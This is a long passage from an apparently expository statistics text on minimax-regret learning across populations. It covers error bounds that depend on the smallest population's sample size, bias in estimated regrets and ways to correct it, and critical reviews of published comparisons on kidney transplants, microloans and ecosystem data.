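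## How much data each population needs

The training methods described so far use estimated regrets, and each population's estimate depends mainly on its own records. A registry with 40,000 patients can therefore produce an inaccurate minimax-regret predictor if one of its binding hospitals supplies only 50 of those patients.

Suppose again that the running example has 600, 300 and 100 records from populations 1, 2 and 3. The fitted slope is the midpoint of the lowest and highest estimated slopes, which are those of populations 1 and 3, so its error depends on the errors in those two estimates. The variance of an estimated slope is about the noise variance divided by the number of records, which is 0.015 for population 1 and 0.01 for population 3. The variance of the midpoint is a quarter of their sum, so its standard error is 0.079. If population 3 had only 10 records, the standard error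 would rise to 0.17, although the dataset would shrink by only 9 per cent. Adding thousands of records from population 2 would not reduce it.

The limiting population is usually the smallest, but a larger one can be limiting if its data are noisier. Population 1, for example, has six times as many records as population 3, but its slope is less precise.

### A bound for a fixed set of populations

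Mo and colleagues bound the error for any loss. Let $\beta_k$ be the best parameters for population $k$ and $n_k$ its number of records. For any other parameters $\theta$, we can average the difference in loss between $\theta$ and $\beta_k$ over these records. Let $r_{n_k}(t)$ be a margin such that, with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-t}$, this average is within $r_{n_k}(t)$ of its expected value for every $\theta$ at once. The number $t$ sets the confidence level. The margin is typically of order $\sqrt{(C+t)/n_k}$, where $C$ measures the complexity of the model class.

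With $K$ populations, take the largest margin, $r = \max_k r_{n_k}(t + \log K)$. With probability at least $1 - 2e^{-t}$, the fitted parameters $\hat\theta$ then satisfy

$$\max_k \text{Regret}_k(\hat\theta) \;\le\; R^* + 4r,$$

where $R^*$ is the minimax regret over these populations.

The proof compares estimated and true regrets. An estimated regret can be too high by at most $2r$, because the loss difference can be off by $r$ and the reference predictor may overfit its own records, which can add another $r$. It can be too low by at most $r$. Since $\hat\theta$ minimises the largest estimated regret, its largest true regret is at most $3r$ above $R^*$, which is slightly better than the theorem's bound.

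For linear regression with $p$ coefficients, the error is of order $\sqrt{(p + \log K + t)/n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest population. The number of populations, $K$, has little effect on the error. With ten coefficients and $t = 3$, going from 10 hospitals to 100 raises it by about 7 per cent if the smallest hospital stays the same size. Halving the error requires four times as many records from that hospital.

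The bound covers the observed populations and their mixtures. In a simulation with 25 populations, Mo and colleagues raised the number of records in each from 100 to 1,600 and measured the worst regret over new populations. This regret levelled off, as we would expect, because more records cannot remove the error from observing few populations.

### When the error falls faster

Mo and colleagues give a second bound for losses where the variance of the loss difference is at most a constant times its mean. Squared error with bounded responses and predictions is an example, if the model class is convex. The bound is

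$$\max_k \text{Regret}_k(\hat\theta) \;\le\; R^* + 4\sqrt{3R^*}\,r + (4 + 2\sqrt6)\,r^2.$$

Up to logarithms, $r^2$ is of order $1/n_{\min}$, while $r$ is of order $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$. The faster rate therefore applies when $R^* = 0$, that is, when one predictor is best for every population. If $R^*$ is small but positive, the $r^2$ term dominates until $r$ falls to about $0.8\sqrt{R^*}$, after which the error falls at the slower rate.

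The running example shows why disagreement slows learning. At a slope of $3 + e$, the largest regret is

$$(2 + |e|)^2 = 4 + 4|e| + e^2,$$

because a move in either direction takes the slope farther from population 1 or population 3. With a single population, the same error would cost only $e^2$. For the standard error of 0.079, the extra regret averages about 0.26 in the first case and 0.006 in the second.

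### Shares as maximum weights

Agarwal and Zhang state their bounds for $n$ records from one training distribution, reweighted so that the weights average 1. To represent a group that makes up 10 per cent of that distribution, we give its members a weight of 10 and everyone else a weight of 0. The maximum weight $B$ is therefore 10, and in general it is one divided by the group's share.

Their general bound has an error of order

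$$\sqrt{\frac{v\,d}{n}} + \frac{B\,d}{n},$$

where $v$ is the average squared weight and $d$ combines the complexity of the model class, the logarithm of the number of groups and the confidence level. For this group, $v = 0.1 \times 10^2 = 10$. Since the group has about $n/10$ records, the error is the same as for a sample of that size. The simplified version in the paper's introduction, $B/\sqrt n$, is about three times too pessimistic here.

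For squared error and a convex model class, the error becomes

$$O\Bigl(\sqrt{R^*\,Bd/n} + Bd/n\Bigr).$$

Agarwal and Zhang summarise this as a rate of $B/n$. That is correct if $R^* = 0$, or if we only need the largest regret to stay below some constant multiple of $R^*$ plus a term of order $B/n$. When populations conflict, the gap between the largest regret and $R^*$ does not in general close at rate $1/n$, as the example above shows.

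### Why worst risk can be slower to learn

The fast rate for regret depends on noise cancelling. If $f_k$ is the best predictor for population $k$ in a convex class, Agarwal and Zhang show that

$$E_k\bigl(f(X) - f_k(X)\bigr)^2 \le \text{Regret}_k(f).$$

A predictor with small regret therefore makes nearly the same predictions as $f_k$. The same noise enters the losses of both predictors, so the difference between their losses varies little from one record to the next. For example, if the noise in population 1 is normally distributed, the average loss of a slope of 1.1 over 600 records has a standard error of 0.52, while the average difference in loss between slopes 1.1 and 1 has a standard error of about 0.025.

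Minimising the worst risk requires comparing the noisy averages themselves. Suppose hospital A treats only children, hospital B treats only adults, and the predictor returns one number for each age group. Both hospitals have a noise variance of 1 and supply 200 records. The hospitals do not conflict, because the predictor can return each one's own mean. The minimax-regret fit does this, with an average regret of $1/200 = 0.005$ at each hospital.

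Each of the two estimated noise levels has a standard error of about 0.1. If A's estimate is 0.1 above B's, any prediction for adults that raises B's estimated risk by at most 0.1 leaves the largest estimated risk unchanged. The worst-risk software may return any of these predictions, so the true risk at B may be about 0.1 too high. This error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$.

Agarwal and Zhang also prove a $1/\sqrt n$ lower bound for worst risk, but their example does not show a difference between the two criteria. All responses within a population are identical, so there is no noise and risk equals regret. The error arises because their estimator divides a population's total loss by its expected number of records instead of its actual number. The minimax-regret fit would have the same error, and dividing by the actual number would remove it from both.

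### Noise in the estimated regrets

Although noise cancels from the true regret, it returns when the analyst has to estimate the reference predictor. For linear regression, the regret computed on the training records is

$$(\theta - \hat\beta_k)^{\mathsf T}\,\hat\Sigma_k\,(\theta - \hat\beta_k),$$

with the estimated coefficients $\hat\beta_k$ in place of the true ones and the sample second moments $\hat\Sigma_k$ in place of $\Sigma_k$. Suppose the linear model is correct, the noise variance is constant, and we treat the covariates as fixed. For a fixed $\theta$, the average of this quantity over repeated samples is

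$$(\theta - \beta_k)^{\mathsf T}\,\hat\Sigma_k\,(\theta - \beta_k) + \frac{p\,\sigma_k^2}{n_k}.$$

The second term is the reference predictor's average squared error at the observed covariates. It is 1.8 with ten coefficients, a noise variance of 9 and 50 records. Overfitting lowers the reference predictor's average training loss from 9 to 7.2, so every other predictor looks 1.8 worse by comparison.

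A small, noisy population can appear to have the largest regret when it does not. If a predictor has a true regret of 4 at a hospital with 10,000 records and 3 at the small hospital, the estimates will average about 4 and 4.8. Training would then move the predictor towards the small hospital's estimated coefficients, which differ mostly because they are imprecise.

The loss of accuracy is clearest when the same predictor is best for every population. Suppose two hospitals have the same ten coefficients, the same second moments and a noise variance of 9, but one has 50 records and the other 5,000. The minimax-regret fit is the midpoint of their estimated coefficients, so it gives the 50 records as much influence as the 5,000. Its average true regret is 0.45, compared with 0.018 for a fit to the pooled records. Both regrets would fall to zero with unlimited data.

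### Correcting the estimates

A simple correction for linear models is to divide the reference predictor's sum of squared residuals by $n_k - p$ instead of $n_k$. In the example, this raises the average reference loss from 7.2 to 9 and removes the bias. If the small hospital's estimated coefficients are off by a typical amount, the corrected fit for the two hospitals is almost the same as the large hospital's own fit, with a regret of about 0.02. Neural networks and random forests have no equally simple count of coefficients, so this formula does not apply to them.

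Held-out records can be used with any model, but they reverse the bias. On new responses at the same covariates, the reference predictor's loss averages $9 + 1.8 = 10.8$ because its coefficients contain errors, so the shared predictor's regret looks 1.8 too low. With five-fold cross-validation, each reference fit uses only 40 records, which increases the bias to about 2.25. The small hospital may now look well served when it is not. This is arguably worse than overstating its regret, since the method is meant to protect it.

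Neither correction removes random error. Even if the analyst knew the small hospital's best predictor exactly, an estimate of a regret of 4 from 50 records would have a standard error of at least 1.7.

Sharing part of the model between populations reduces both problems. If the effects of the predictors hardly vary between hospitals, as in Ontario, the analyst can estimate them from all hospitals together and give each hospital only its own intercept. Estimating one coefficient per hospital instead of ten reduces the bias in the example from 1.8 to about 0.18. But if a small hospital's effects do differ, its reference predictor would not reflect the difference, and the estimated regret would be too low.

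There are also limits to what sharing can save. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, study yes-or-no classification in which one classifier is best for all $K$ populations, so nothing conflicts. Let $d$ be the complexity of the class and $\varepsilon$ the allowed excess error. Without label noise, about $(d + K)/\varepsilon$ records in total are enough. With a constant rate of wrong labels, the total must be at least of order

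$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon} + K \min\Bigl\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2},\, \frac{d}{\varepsilon}\Bigr\}.$$

The second term appears because the learner must either check the shared classifier in each population or learn a separate one there. Checking whether the error rate is 25 or 26 per cent takes on the order of $1/0.01^2 = 10{,}000$ records. Ignoring constants, learning a separate classifier from a class with $d = 10$ takes only 1,000 records, so sharing saves no data. With $d = 1{,}000$, learning a separate classifier takes 100,000 records, and sharing can reduce this to about 10,000 per population.

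Hanashiro and colleagues prove that learning requires on the order of $K\sqrt d/\varepsilon$ additional samples when the target is each population's own unknown lowest error, as it is for regret. This term dominates only for very complex classes, with $d$ above $1/\varepsilon^2$. Their learner may return a different classifier for each population, and requiring a single one cannot make the task easier.

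### Rescaling the regrets

Agarwal and Zhang propose dividing each estimated regret by a factor that reflects its uncertainty. For squared error this factor is the maximum weight, so with labelled groups the criterion multiplies each regret by the group's share of the training data. When one predictor is best for all groups, the error for each group then depends on how many records that group has, instead of how many the smallest group has. In the example of two hospitals with equal coefficients, rescaling lowers the average regret from 0.45 to about 0.03.

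When populations conflict, rescaling gives up much of the protection for small ones. In the running example, the criterion becomes the largest of $0.6(\theta-1)^2$, $0.3(\theta-2)^2$ and $0.1(\theta-5)^2$. The slope falls from 3 to 2.16, and population 3's regret roughly doubles, from 4 to 8.07. The version for general losses weights each regret by roughly the square root of the population's share, which gives a slope of 2.56 and a regret of 5.96 for population 3. Both versions depend on the training shares, which the original criterion was meant to avoid, so it seems better to correct the bias first and rescale only if the analyst accepts less protection for small populations.

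*Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) extends the idea to training with a separate sample budget $n_i$ for each population. Its aim is an error of order $\sqrt{(\log K)/n_i}$ in population $i$. For worst risk, *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) obtains a rate of

$$\Bigl(\frac{1}{n_{\min}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}\Bigr)\log K.$$

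The smallest population still affects the others, but only through $1/n_{\min}$. Ignoring constants, a population with 10,000 records loses little as long as the smallest has at least 100.

### Unstable weights and stable predictions

The two-step method fits each population separately and then estimates the weights from the target's covariates. Zhang and colleagues bound the distance between the resulting predictor $\hat f$ and the true minimax-regret predictor $f^*$. With probability above $1 - 1/t - 1/t^2$, for $t > 1$,

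$$\|\hat f - f^*\| \le \sqrt{2K}\Bigl[\delta + 2M \min\Bigl\{\frac{1.5\,tK^2}{\lambda}\Bigl(\frac{4M\delta}{\sqrt{tK}} + \delta^2 + \frac{4M^2}{\sqrt{n_Q}}\Bigr),\, \sqrt2\Bigr\}\Bigr].$$

Distances are root-mean-square differences over the target's covariates. $\delta$ is the largest error of any separately fitted predictor, and it usually comes from the smallest population. Outcomes lie between $-M$ and $M$, the target sample has $n_Q$ people, and $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $\Gamma$ of average products. The first $\delta$ is the direct error in the predictors, and the rest is the effect of errors in the weights.

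If one population's predictor is nearly a linear combination of the others, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the bound becomes useless. In the earlier example with three hospital models and four patients, $\lambda$ is 0.00046 when we measure predictions as probabilities. Even with perfect models and $t = 2$, for which the bound is guaranteed to hold with a probability of only 25 per cent, the weight term stays at its cap unless the target sample has more than 27 billion patients.

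The weights can be unstable in such cases. In the earlier example of four populations at the corners of a square, changing the last coefficients from (4, 4) to (3.99, 3.99) puts half the weight on (4, 0) and half on (0, 4). Changing them to (4.01, 4.01) puts all the weight on (0, 0) and (4.01, 4.01). But between these two cases, the minimax-regret coefficients only move from (2, 2) to (2.005, 2.005).

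The predictions are stable more generally, as we can see from the enclosing ball. Suppose the target sample is large enough that the only errors are in the fitted predictors. The true predictor $f^*$ is within $\sqrt{R^*} + \delta$ of every fitted one, so the centre $\hat f$ of the smallest ball around the fitted predictors is too. It is therefore within $\sqrt{R^*} + 2\delta$ of every true regression function. At the least favourable weights, the average regret of any predictor $f$ is $R^* + \|f - f^*\|^2$, which cannot exceed its largest regret. Hence

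$$\|\hat f - f^*\|^2 \;\le\; 4\delta\sqrt{R^*} + 4\delta^2.$$

The same quantity bounds how far the largest regret of $\hat f$ exceeds $R^*$, and this bound does not involve $\lambda$. Nearly dependent predictors can therefore make the weights unstable without making the predictions unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues also tested unequal sample sizes in simulations with ten sites, five covariates and 5,000 records in total. In one design, half the sites had 250 records each and the rest had 750. In another, one site had about 2,630 and the others had about 260 each. The worst-case error of the minimax-regret predictor stayed stable across these designs, while the pooled predictor's error depended heavily on which sites were large. The noise variance was 1, so we can't infer from these results how the method performs with 50 very noisy records.

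### Groups defined by covariates

Research on multi-group learning gives error rates that depend on each group's own size, but its groups differ from the populations considered so far. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) defines a group as a set of covariate values, such as everyone over 60 or everyone with diabetes, and allows groups to overlap. All the data come from one joint distribution, so there is a single relationship between covariates and response.

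Different groups may still have different best predictors within a limited benchmark class. But the learner may return a predictor outside that class, which can use the covariates to apply different rules to different patients. With enough data, this predictor's excess risk relative to each group's benchmark can fall to zero or below. A shared predictor cannot achieve this for hospitals with conflicting responses.

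The method of Sun and colleagues pairs every benchmark predictor with every group. It goes through the records one at a time, considers only the pairs whose group contains the current record, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. The final predictor randomises among the benchmarks, using the weights averaged over all the steps. If there are $F$ benchmark predictors and $G$ groups, and a fraction $\pi_g$ of people belong to group $g$, its excess risk there is of order

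$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(FG)}{n\,\pi_g}} \quad\text{in general, and}\quad \frac{\log(FG)}{n\,\pi_g}$$

under an extra condition, up to terms that grow even more slowly than the logarithm. For 1,000 predictors, 20 groups and a group with 1,000 of 10,000 records, these expressions are about 0.1 and 0.01 before constants.

The condition requires that, for every mixture of predictors the method could produce, the average squared difference in loss from the group's best predictor is at most a constant times the average difference. For yes-or-no outcomes, it holds if the class contains the best possible classifier for the group and the outcome probabilities in that group are at least a fixed distance from one half. The analyst does not need to know which groups satisfy the condition. The same predictor has the fast rate on those groups and the slow rate on the others.

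A weaker condition, that the best predictor has a clear advantage on average over each whole group, does not guarantee the fast rate. Sun and colleagues construct problems that meet this condition but in which every learner still has an error of order $1/\sqrt{n\pi_g}$ on some group. The advantage gives the fast rate only if it also holds in every region where people belong to exactly the same groups.

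An analyst could apply these rates to hospitals by adding the hospital's identity to the covariates, but patients with identical medical records could then receive different scores.

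## Checking a fitted predictor and what comparisons have found

A predictor that minimises the largest estimated regret in the training records may do worse on new patients, especially in a small population. Before relying on it, the analyst should measure its risk and regret in each population on records not used in training. The analyst should also test the pooled and worst-risk predictors this way, because a predictor's regret is hard to judge without alternatives to compare it with.

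### A specimen check

Suppose the analyst in the running example collects 200 more records from each population. For each new record, they subtract the loss of that population's reference predictor from the loss of the shared predictor. The average of these differences within a population estimates the shared predictor's regret for that population. The table shows the results for a slope of 3. For simplicity, each estimate equals its expected value, and the covariate and noise are normally distributed.

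| Population | Risk (95% interval) | Regret (95% interval) | Weight | Regret if left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 (10.5 to 15.5) | 4.0 (2.2 to 5.8) | 0.5 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 2.0 (1.6 to 2.4) | 1.0 (0.7 to 1.3) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 5.0 (4.0 to 6.0) | 4.0 (3.0 to 5.0) | 0.5 | 12.25 |

Population 1 has by far the highest risk, but its regret is the same as population 3's. Its regret is harder to estimate because its noise is greater. Subtracting the reference predictor's loss from the fitted predictor's loss on each record cancels much of this noise. If the analyst measured the two losses on separate sets of 200 records, the standard error for population 1 would be 1.58 instead of 0.94. Errors in the reference predictors make held-out regrets slightly too low, here by less than 0.02.

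The weights show that populations 1 and 3 are binding. For the last column, the analyst refits the predictor without one population and measures the regret in the omitted population. Leaving out population 2 changes nothing. Without population 3, the slope falls to 1.5 and the regret in population 3 rises to 12.25, three times the reported maximum. So only its own records protect population 3, and a similar hospital missing from the data would have had no protection.

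The comparison with the other predictors should include both the average risk and the largest regret. Minimising the largest regret lowers it from 10.89 with the pooled slope to 4, but raises the average risk from 7.21 to 8.90.

Held-out records from the same populations cannot reveal every problem. Nietert and Kuhn prove that a predictor fitted in the ordinary way can have unbounded regret in a population very close to the training one if a covariate hardly varies in training. For example, if a covariate has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 with the response, its fitted coefficient is 10. At a new hospital where the covariate has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the response, the regret is 100. Minimising the largest regret would not prevent this if the covariate hardly varied at any of the observed hospitals, so checking the spread of each covariate is also worthwhile.

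### Why the largest estimate is too high

Even if each population's estimated regret is correct on average, the largest estimate tends to be too high, because a population is more likely to have the largest estimate when its error is positive. Suppose several hospitals have the same true regret, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard error $s$. The largest estimate then exceeds the true regret by an average of $0.56s$ for two hospitals, $1.54s$ for ten and $2.51s$ for 100.

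This bias affects the minimax-regret predictor more than most, because the binding populations have equal regrets. In the example, populations 1 and 3 both have a true regret of 4 under the minimax-regret slope, but the larger of their two estimates averages 4.42. The pooled slope has hardly any of this bias, because population 3's regret of 10.89 is so far above the others that its estimate is almost always the largest. Comparing the slopes by their largest estimated regrets therefore slightly understates the advantage of the minimax-regret slope.

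The analyst can avoid the bias by splitting the held-out records in two, using one half to find the population with the largest estimated regret and the other half to estimate that population's regret. The analyst may select the wrong population, so the estimate of the largest regret is on average a little too low instead.

The analyst can set an upper limit on the largest regret by calculating a one-sided 95 per cent upper limit on each population's regret and taking the highest. This is at least as high as the limit for the population that is truly worst, so it exceeds the true maximum with at least 95 per cent probability, however many populations there are. In the specimen it is about 5.5.

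### Simulated populations

In the main published comparisons, researchers tested a method they were proposing against others, so the design of their tests deserves a close look.

Mo and colleagues simulated 100 training populations with 1,000 records each and measured each method's largest regret over 10,000 new populations. Each record had five independent covariates with variance 1. In the default design, a population's coefficients came from a ball of radius 1 around (1, 3, 3, 3, 3) with 80 per cent probability, and otherwise from a ball of radius 3 around (3, 3, 3, 3, 3), which contains the smaller ball. The noise variance was 5 plus half the squared length of the coefficient vector.

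They then varied the share of populations from the larger ball, the noise multiplier (one half by default), and a common effect added to every coefficient. Because the design is so regular, we can calculate the largest regret each method would have with unlimited data from every possible population:

| Design | Pooled | Worst-risk | Baseline-gain | Minimax-regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 21.2 | 36 | 36 | 9 |
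| All populations from the larger ball | 9 | 36 | 36 | 9 |
| Noise multiplier of 0.25 | 21.2 | 21.9 | 36 | 9 |
| Equal noise everywhere | 21.2 | 9 | 36 | 9 |
| Common effect of −2, noise unchanged | 21.2 | 36 | 27.4 | 9 |

The minimax-regret coefficients are always at the centre of the larger ball. The pooled coefficients move away from that centre as more populations come from the smaller ball. The worst-risk coefficients move towards the noisiest populations, and at the default noise multiplier they reach the edge of the ball and match the coefficients of the single noisiest population.

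In the simulations, the pooled predictor's largest regret rose substantially as fewer populations came from the larger ball, and the worst-risk predictor's rose as the noise became more uneven. The baseline-gain predictor's largest regret was unstable when the common effect changed. The minimax-regret predictor's largest regret was the lowest overall, and the pooled predictor matched it when all populations came from the larger ball.

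Each method did best or nearly best on the measure it was designed to optimise. In the default design, the minimax-regret coefficients are 1.6 units from the pooled ones, which raises the average risk by $1.6^2 = 2.56$ in the limit of unlimited data. This increase is modest compared with the drop in the largest regret, from 21.2 to 9. But these conditions are nearly ideal for the method: the linear model is correct, every population has 200 records per coefficient, and the new populations come from the same collection as the old ones. The simulations confirm that the theory works with good data, but they don't measure how often real hospitals differ in this way.

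### Kidney transplants

The transplant study is a harder test. Mo and colleagues predicted the time from a kidney transplant to graft failure or death, after transforming it to reduce skewness. The covariates included the patient's age, body mass index, time on dialysis and other illnesses, and features of the donor kidney. In each of 30 repetitions, they held out 100 random patients from each of the 100 centres and trained on the rest of the 41,799 patients, which left the smallest centre with 110 training records.

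On the original data, the four methods had similar largest regrets, and the pooled predictor did slightly better than the others. This is the study's most important result for deciding whether to use minimax regret, because it is the only one from unaltered data.

Pooling can give a smaller largest regret than minimising the estimated largest regret does, if the centres differ little compared with the errors in their estimates. Suppose that 100 equally large centres all have the same slope, and their estimated slopes differ only through normally distributed sampling error. Pooling in effect averages the 100 estimates, while minimising the largest regret takes the midpoint of the highest and lowest. The variance of this midpoint is about nine times that of the average. Minimising the largest regret would do better only if the true slopes differed enough to outweigh this loss of precision.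 Unreliable estimates for small hospitals also seem to have worsened the regret criterion's results in the heart-disease experiment of *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*.

The study's performance measure may also have hidden some differences between the methods. In each repetition, the study took the largest of 100 centres' regrets, each estimated from 100 patients. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and every centre has a true regret of 0.05. Each estimate then has a standard error of about 0.045, so the largest of the 100 averages about 0.16, more than three times the true value. Averaging over 30 repetitions reduces random variation but not this bias. When bias makes up much of each method's score, the methods can look more alike than they are.

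To see what would happen if one centre were more unusual, the researchers altered the data from the centre with the largest sum of regression residuals. They changed its responses in two ways:

- They added random noise with a variance of up to 1, to imitate poor measurement.
- They added up to 0.4 times the sum of the covariates, to imitate an unrecorded factor, such as the quality of aftercare, that changes the effect of every covariate.

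The worst-risk predictor's largest regret rose much faster than the others' as the noise increased. The pooled and baseline-gain predictors became considerably worse as the covariate effects changed. The minimax-regret predictor did at least as well as the other three throughout.

The weaknesses predicted by the theory also appeared with realistic patients and unequal sample sizes, but these results do not show that any actual centre is that unusual. The researchers found differences between centres in coefficients and noise, but on the original data these were too small to give minimax regret an advantage. A network with similar data would have no strong reason to abandon pooling unless it expected to add a centre unlike its present ones.

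The study also included only patients whose transplants eventually failed or who died. Doctors considering a new transplant cannot know whether a patient will be in this group, so the comparison is informative about the methods but does not provide a score a hospital could use.

### Treatment effects at ten simulated sites

Zhang and colleagues also used their simulated trials at ten sites, with 5,000 people in total, to compare the accuracy of minimax regret with that of pooling and the zero-baseline method. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times. They left out worst risk because trial data generally do not identify it.

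In the simpler of two designs, the treatment effect differed between sites only in how steeply it rose with the first covariate when that covariate was positive. Each site's slope came from a cluster around 0 with probability 0.7, and otherwise from a cluster around 3. In the other design, the functional form of the treatment effect also differed between sites.

Minimax regret had the smallest worst-case error in both designs. It did especially well at the binding sites, but at some sites with intermediate effects it had a larger error than the other methods. The conclusions were similar with three methods for estimating each site's effects, and when the target population had different covariate means. Every method had a larger worst-case error in the second design, and the added variety increased the error of pooling the most.

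In a simplified version, seven sites have a coefficient of exactly 0 and three have exactly 3. A shared coefficient $b$ has a regret of $(b-\beta_s)^2/2$ at a site with coefficient $\beta_s$, because the first covariate is positive only half the time. Pooling gives $b = 0.9$, with a regret of 0.41 at the seven sites and 2.21 at the three. Minimax regret gives $b = 1.5$, with a regret of 1.13 at every site. This almost halves the largest regret, but seven of the ten sites do worse than under pooling.

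### Access to small loans

Zhang and colleagues also used data from the four loan experiments described earlier, which differed considerably. In Bosnia, researchers offered loans to individual applicants whom the lender would otherwise have narrowly rejected. In the other three countries, they randomised access by community. Interest rates ranged from 13.5 per cent a year in Morocco to 100 per cent in Mexico.

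The researchers built 12 target populations by resampling households from the four countries in different proportions. They treated the weighted average of the countries' estimated effects as the true effect in each target. Minimax regret put half its weight on Mongolia and half on Morocco. The table gives the mean squared errors, in squared dollars, for six of the targets.

| Target population | Pooled | Minimax-regret | Baseline-gain |
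|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the data | 190 | 404 | 5,019 |
| Equal shares | 296 | 35 | 2,026 |
| Five-eighths Bosnia | 240 | 33 | 2,501 |
| Five-eighths Mexico | 518 | 229 | 1,308 |
| Five-eighths Mongolia | 1,102 | 687 | 497 |
| Five-eighths Morocco | 214 | 515 | 5,418 |

The other six targets each drew 80 per cent of their households from two countries. Minimax regret had the smallest error in five of these six, and in eight of all 12 targets. Pooling had the smallest error in three of the 12, all with a large share of households from Morocco, which supplied the most data. The largest error across the 12 was 687 for minimax regret, 1,102 for pooling and 5,418 for the baseline-gain method.

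This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers could not observe the true effects, so they judged every method against the same country estimates that the minimax-regret predictor combines. Errors in those estimates therefore could not worsen its score, but they could worsen the score of the pooled model, which was fitted separately.

The targets were also fairly moderate, since no country supplied more than five-eighths of the households. If the effect in each country were constant at its average, the minimax-regret prediction of about \$52 would have a squared error of about 2,700 in a population exactly like Mongolia or Morocco, much higher than in any of the targets. Under the same simplification, weighting the four countries equally would predict about \$46. Its largest squared error in the targets dominated by one country would be 835, the same as for minimax regret, so these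 targets would not distinguish the two methods. Equal weighting does worse only in more extreme populations, such as one exactly like Morocco, where its squared error would be about 3,340.

A second test left out one country at a time and used the other three to predict its effects. Pooling was clearly better for the two countries with intermediate effects, with errors of 252 against 408 for minimax regret in Mexico and 114 against 441 in Bosnia. Minimax regret was better for the two extreme countries, with errors of 44 against 139 for pooling in Mongolia and 1,806 against 2,278 in Morocco. Its largest error across the four countries was therefore smaller than pooling's.

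However, the reported errors for Mongolia and Morocco, the extreme countries, are hard to reconcile with the estimated effects. A mean squared error of 44 for Mongolia requires an average prediction within about \$7 of Mongolia's average effect of \$0.18. The prediction combines the models for the other three countries, and the lowest average effect among them is \$27.45. For Morocco, the reported error requires an average prediction of at least \$61, while the highest average effect among the other countries is \$53.77. The models would have to predict very different effects for households in the omitted country than for households in their own countries. Without an explanation, the results for Mongolia and Morocco are weak evidence for the method.

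### Uneven noise when summarising data

Regret can also be useful to an analyst whose real aim is a low worst-case error. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (Fries, Reichstein and colleagues, 2026) studies principal component analysis, which summarises many measurements by a few weighted combinations of them and has no response to predict. The loss is the reconstruction error, the squared error in rebuilding the measurements from the summary. The regret in a population is the shared summary's error minus the error of the best summary for that population alone.

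Suppose each of 20 measurements contains independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the summary keeps five combinations of them. The noise then adds $15\sigma^2$ to the expected reconstruction error of every such summary. If $\sigma^2$ differs between populations, the noise can change which population has the largest error, but it cancels out of the regret.

To test this, Fries and colleagues simulated five populations, each with 2,000 training records and a different amount of noise. They fitted one summary by minimising the largest reconstruction error and another by minimising the largest regret. They judged both by their largest reconstruction error on new records without the added noise, and repeated the experiment 25 times.

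With ten combinations, the two summaries performed almost equally well when the training data had no added noise. When the noise was uneven, the regret-based summary performed about as well as it had without noise, while the other got worse. Ten combinations were enough to reproduce each population's noise-free measurements exactly, so the lowest attainable error without noise was zero. The regret therefore equalled the noise-free reconstruction error, which the researchers wanted to minimise. With only five combinations, the two quantities differ, but the regret-based summary could still do better when the noise was uneven.

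If measurement errors affect the training records but not future ones, minimising regret may give a lower worst risk than minimising the worst risk directly. This argument does not apply if future records will contain the errors too, because the errors are then part of the risk that patients face.

Fries and colleagues also analysed measurements from a worldwide network of towers that record the exchange of carbon dioxide, water and energy between land and air. In each of 20 random splits, they fitted summaries to five regions of the world and tested them on eight others. They divided each region's regret by that region's total variance, because some regions varied more than others. In 16 of the splits, the regret-based summary explained more of the variance in the worst test region than a pooled summary did. The median improvement was 7 percentage points. On the regions used for fitting,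 the average share of variance explained was a median of 7.5 per cent lower than with pooling.

The researchers report a p-value of about 0.01 for winning 16 splits out of 20. But the splits reuse the same 13 regions, so they are not independent and the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. Giving every region equal weight also improved on pooling, though usually by less than minimising regret did. Some of the gain over pooling therefore came from not letting the regions with the most data dominate. An analyst who compares minimax regret only with the ordinary pooled predictor would credit it with all of that gain, so the analyst should test an equally weighted predictor as well.

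In another analysis of ecosystem properties on different continents, minimising the largest reconstruction error as a share of total variance improved the result for the worst continent more than minimising regret did. The researchers measured this on the same continents they had used for fitting, using the quantity that the reconstruction method optimises, so minimising regret could not have done better on this measure.
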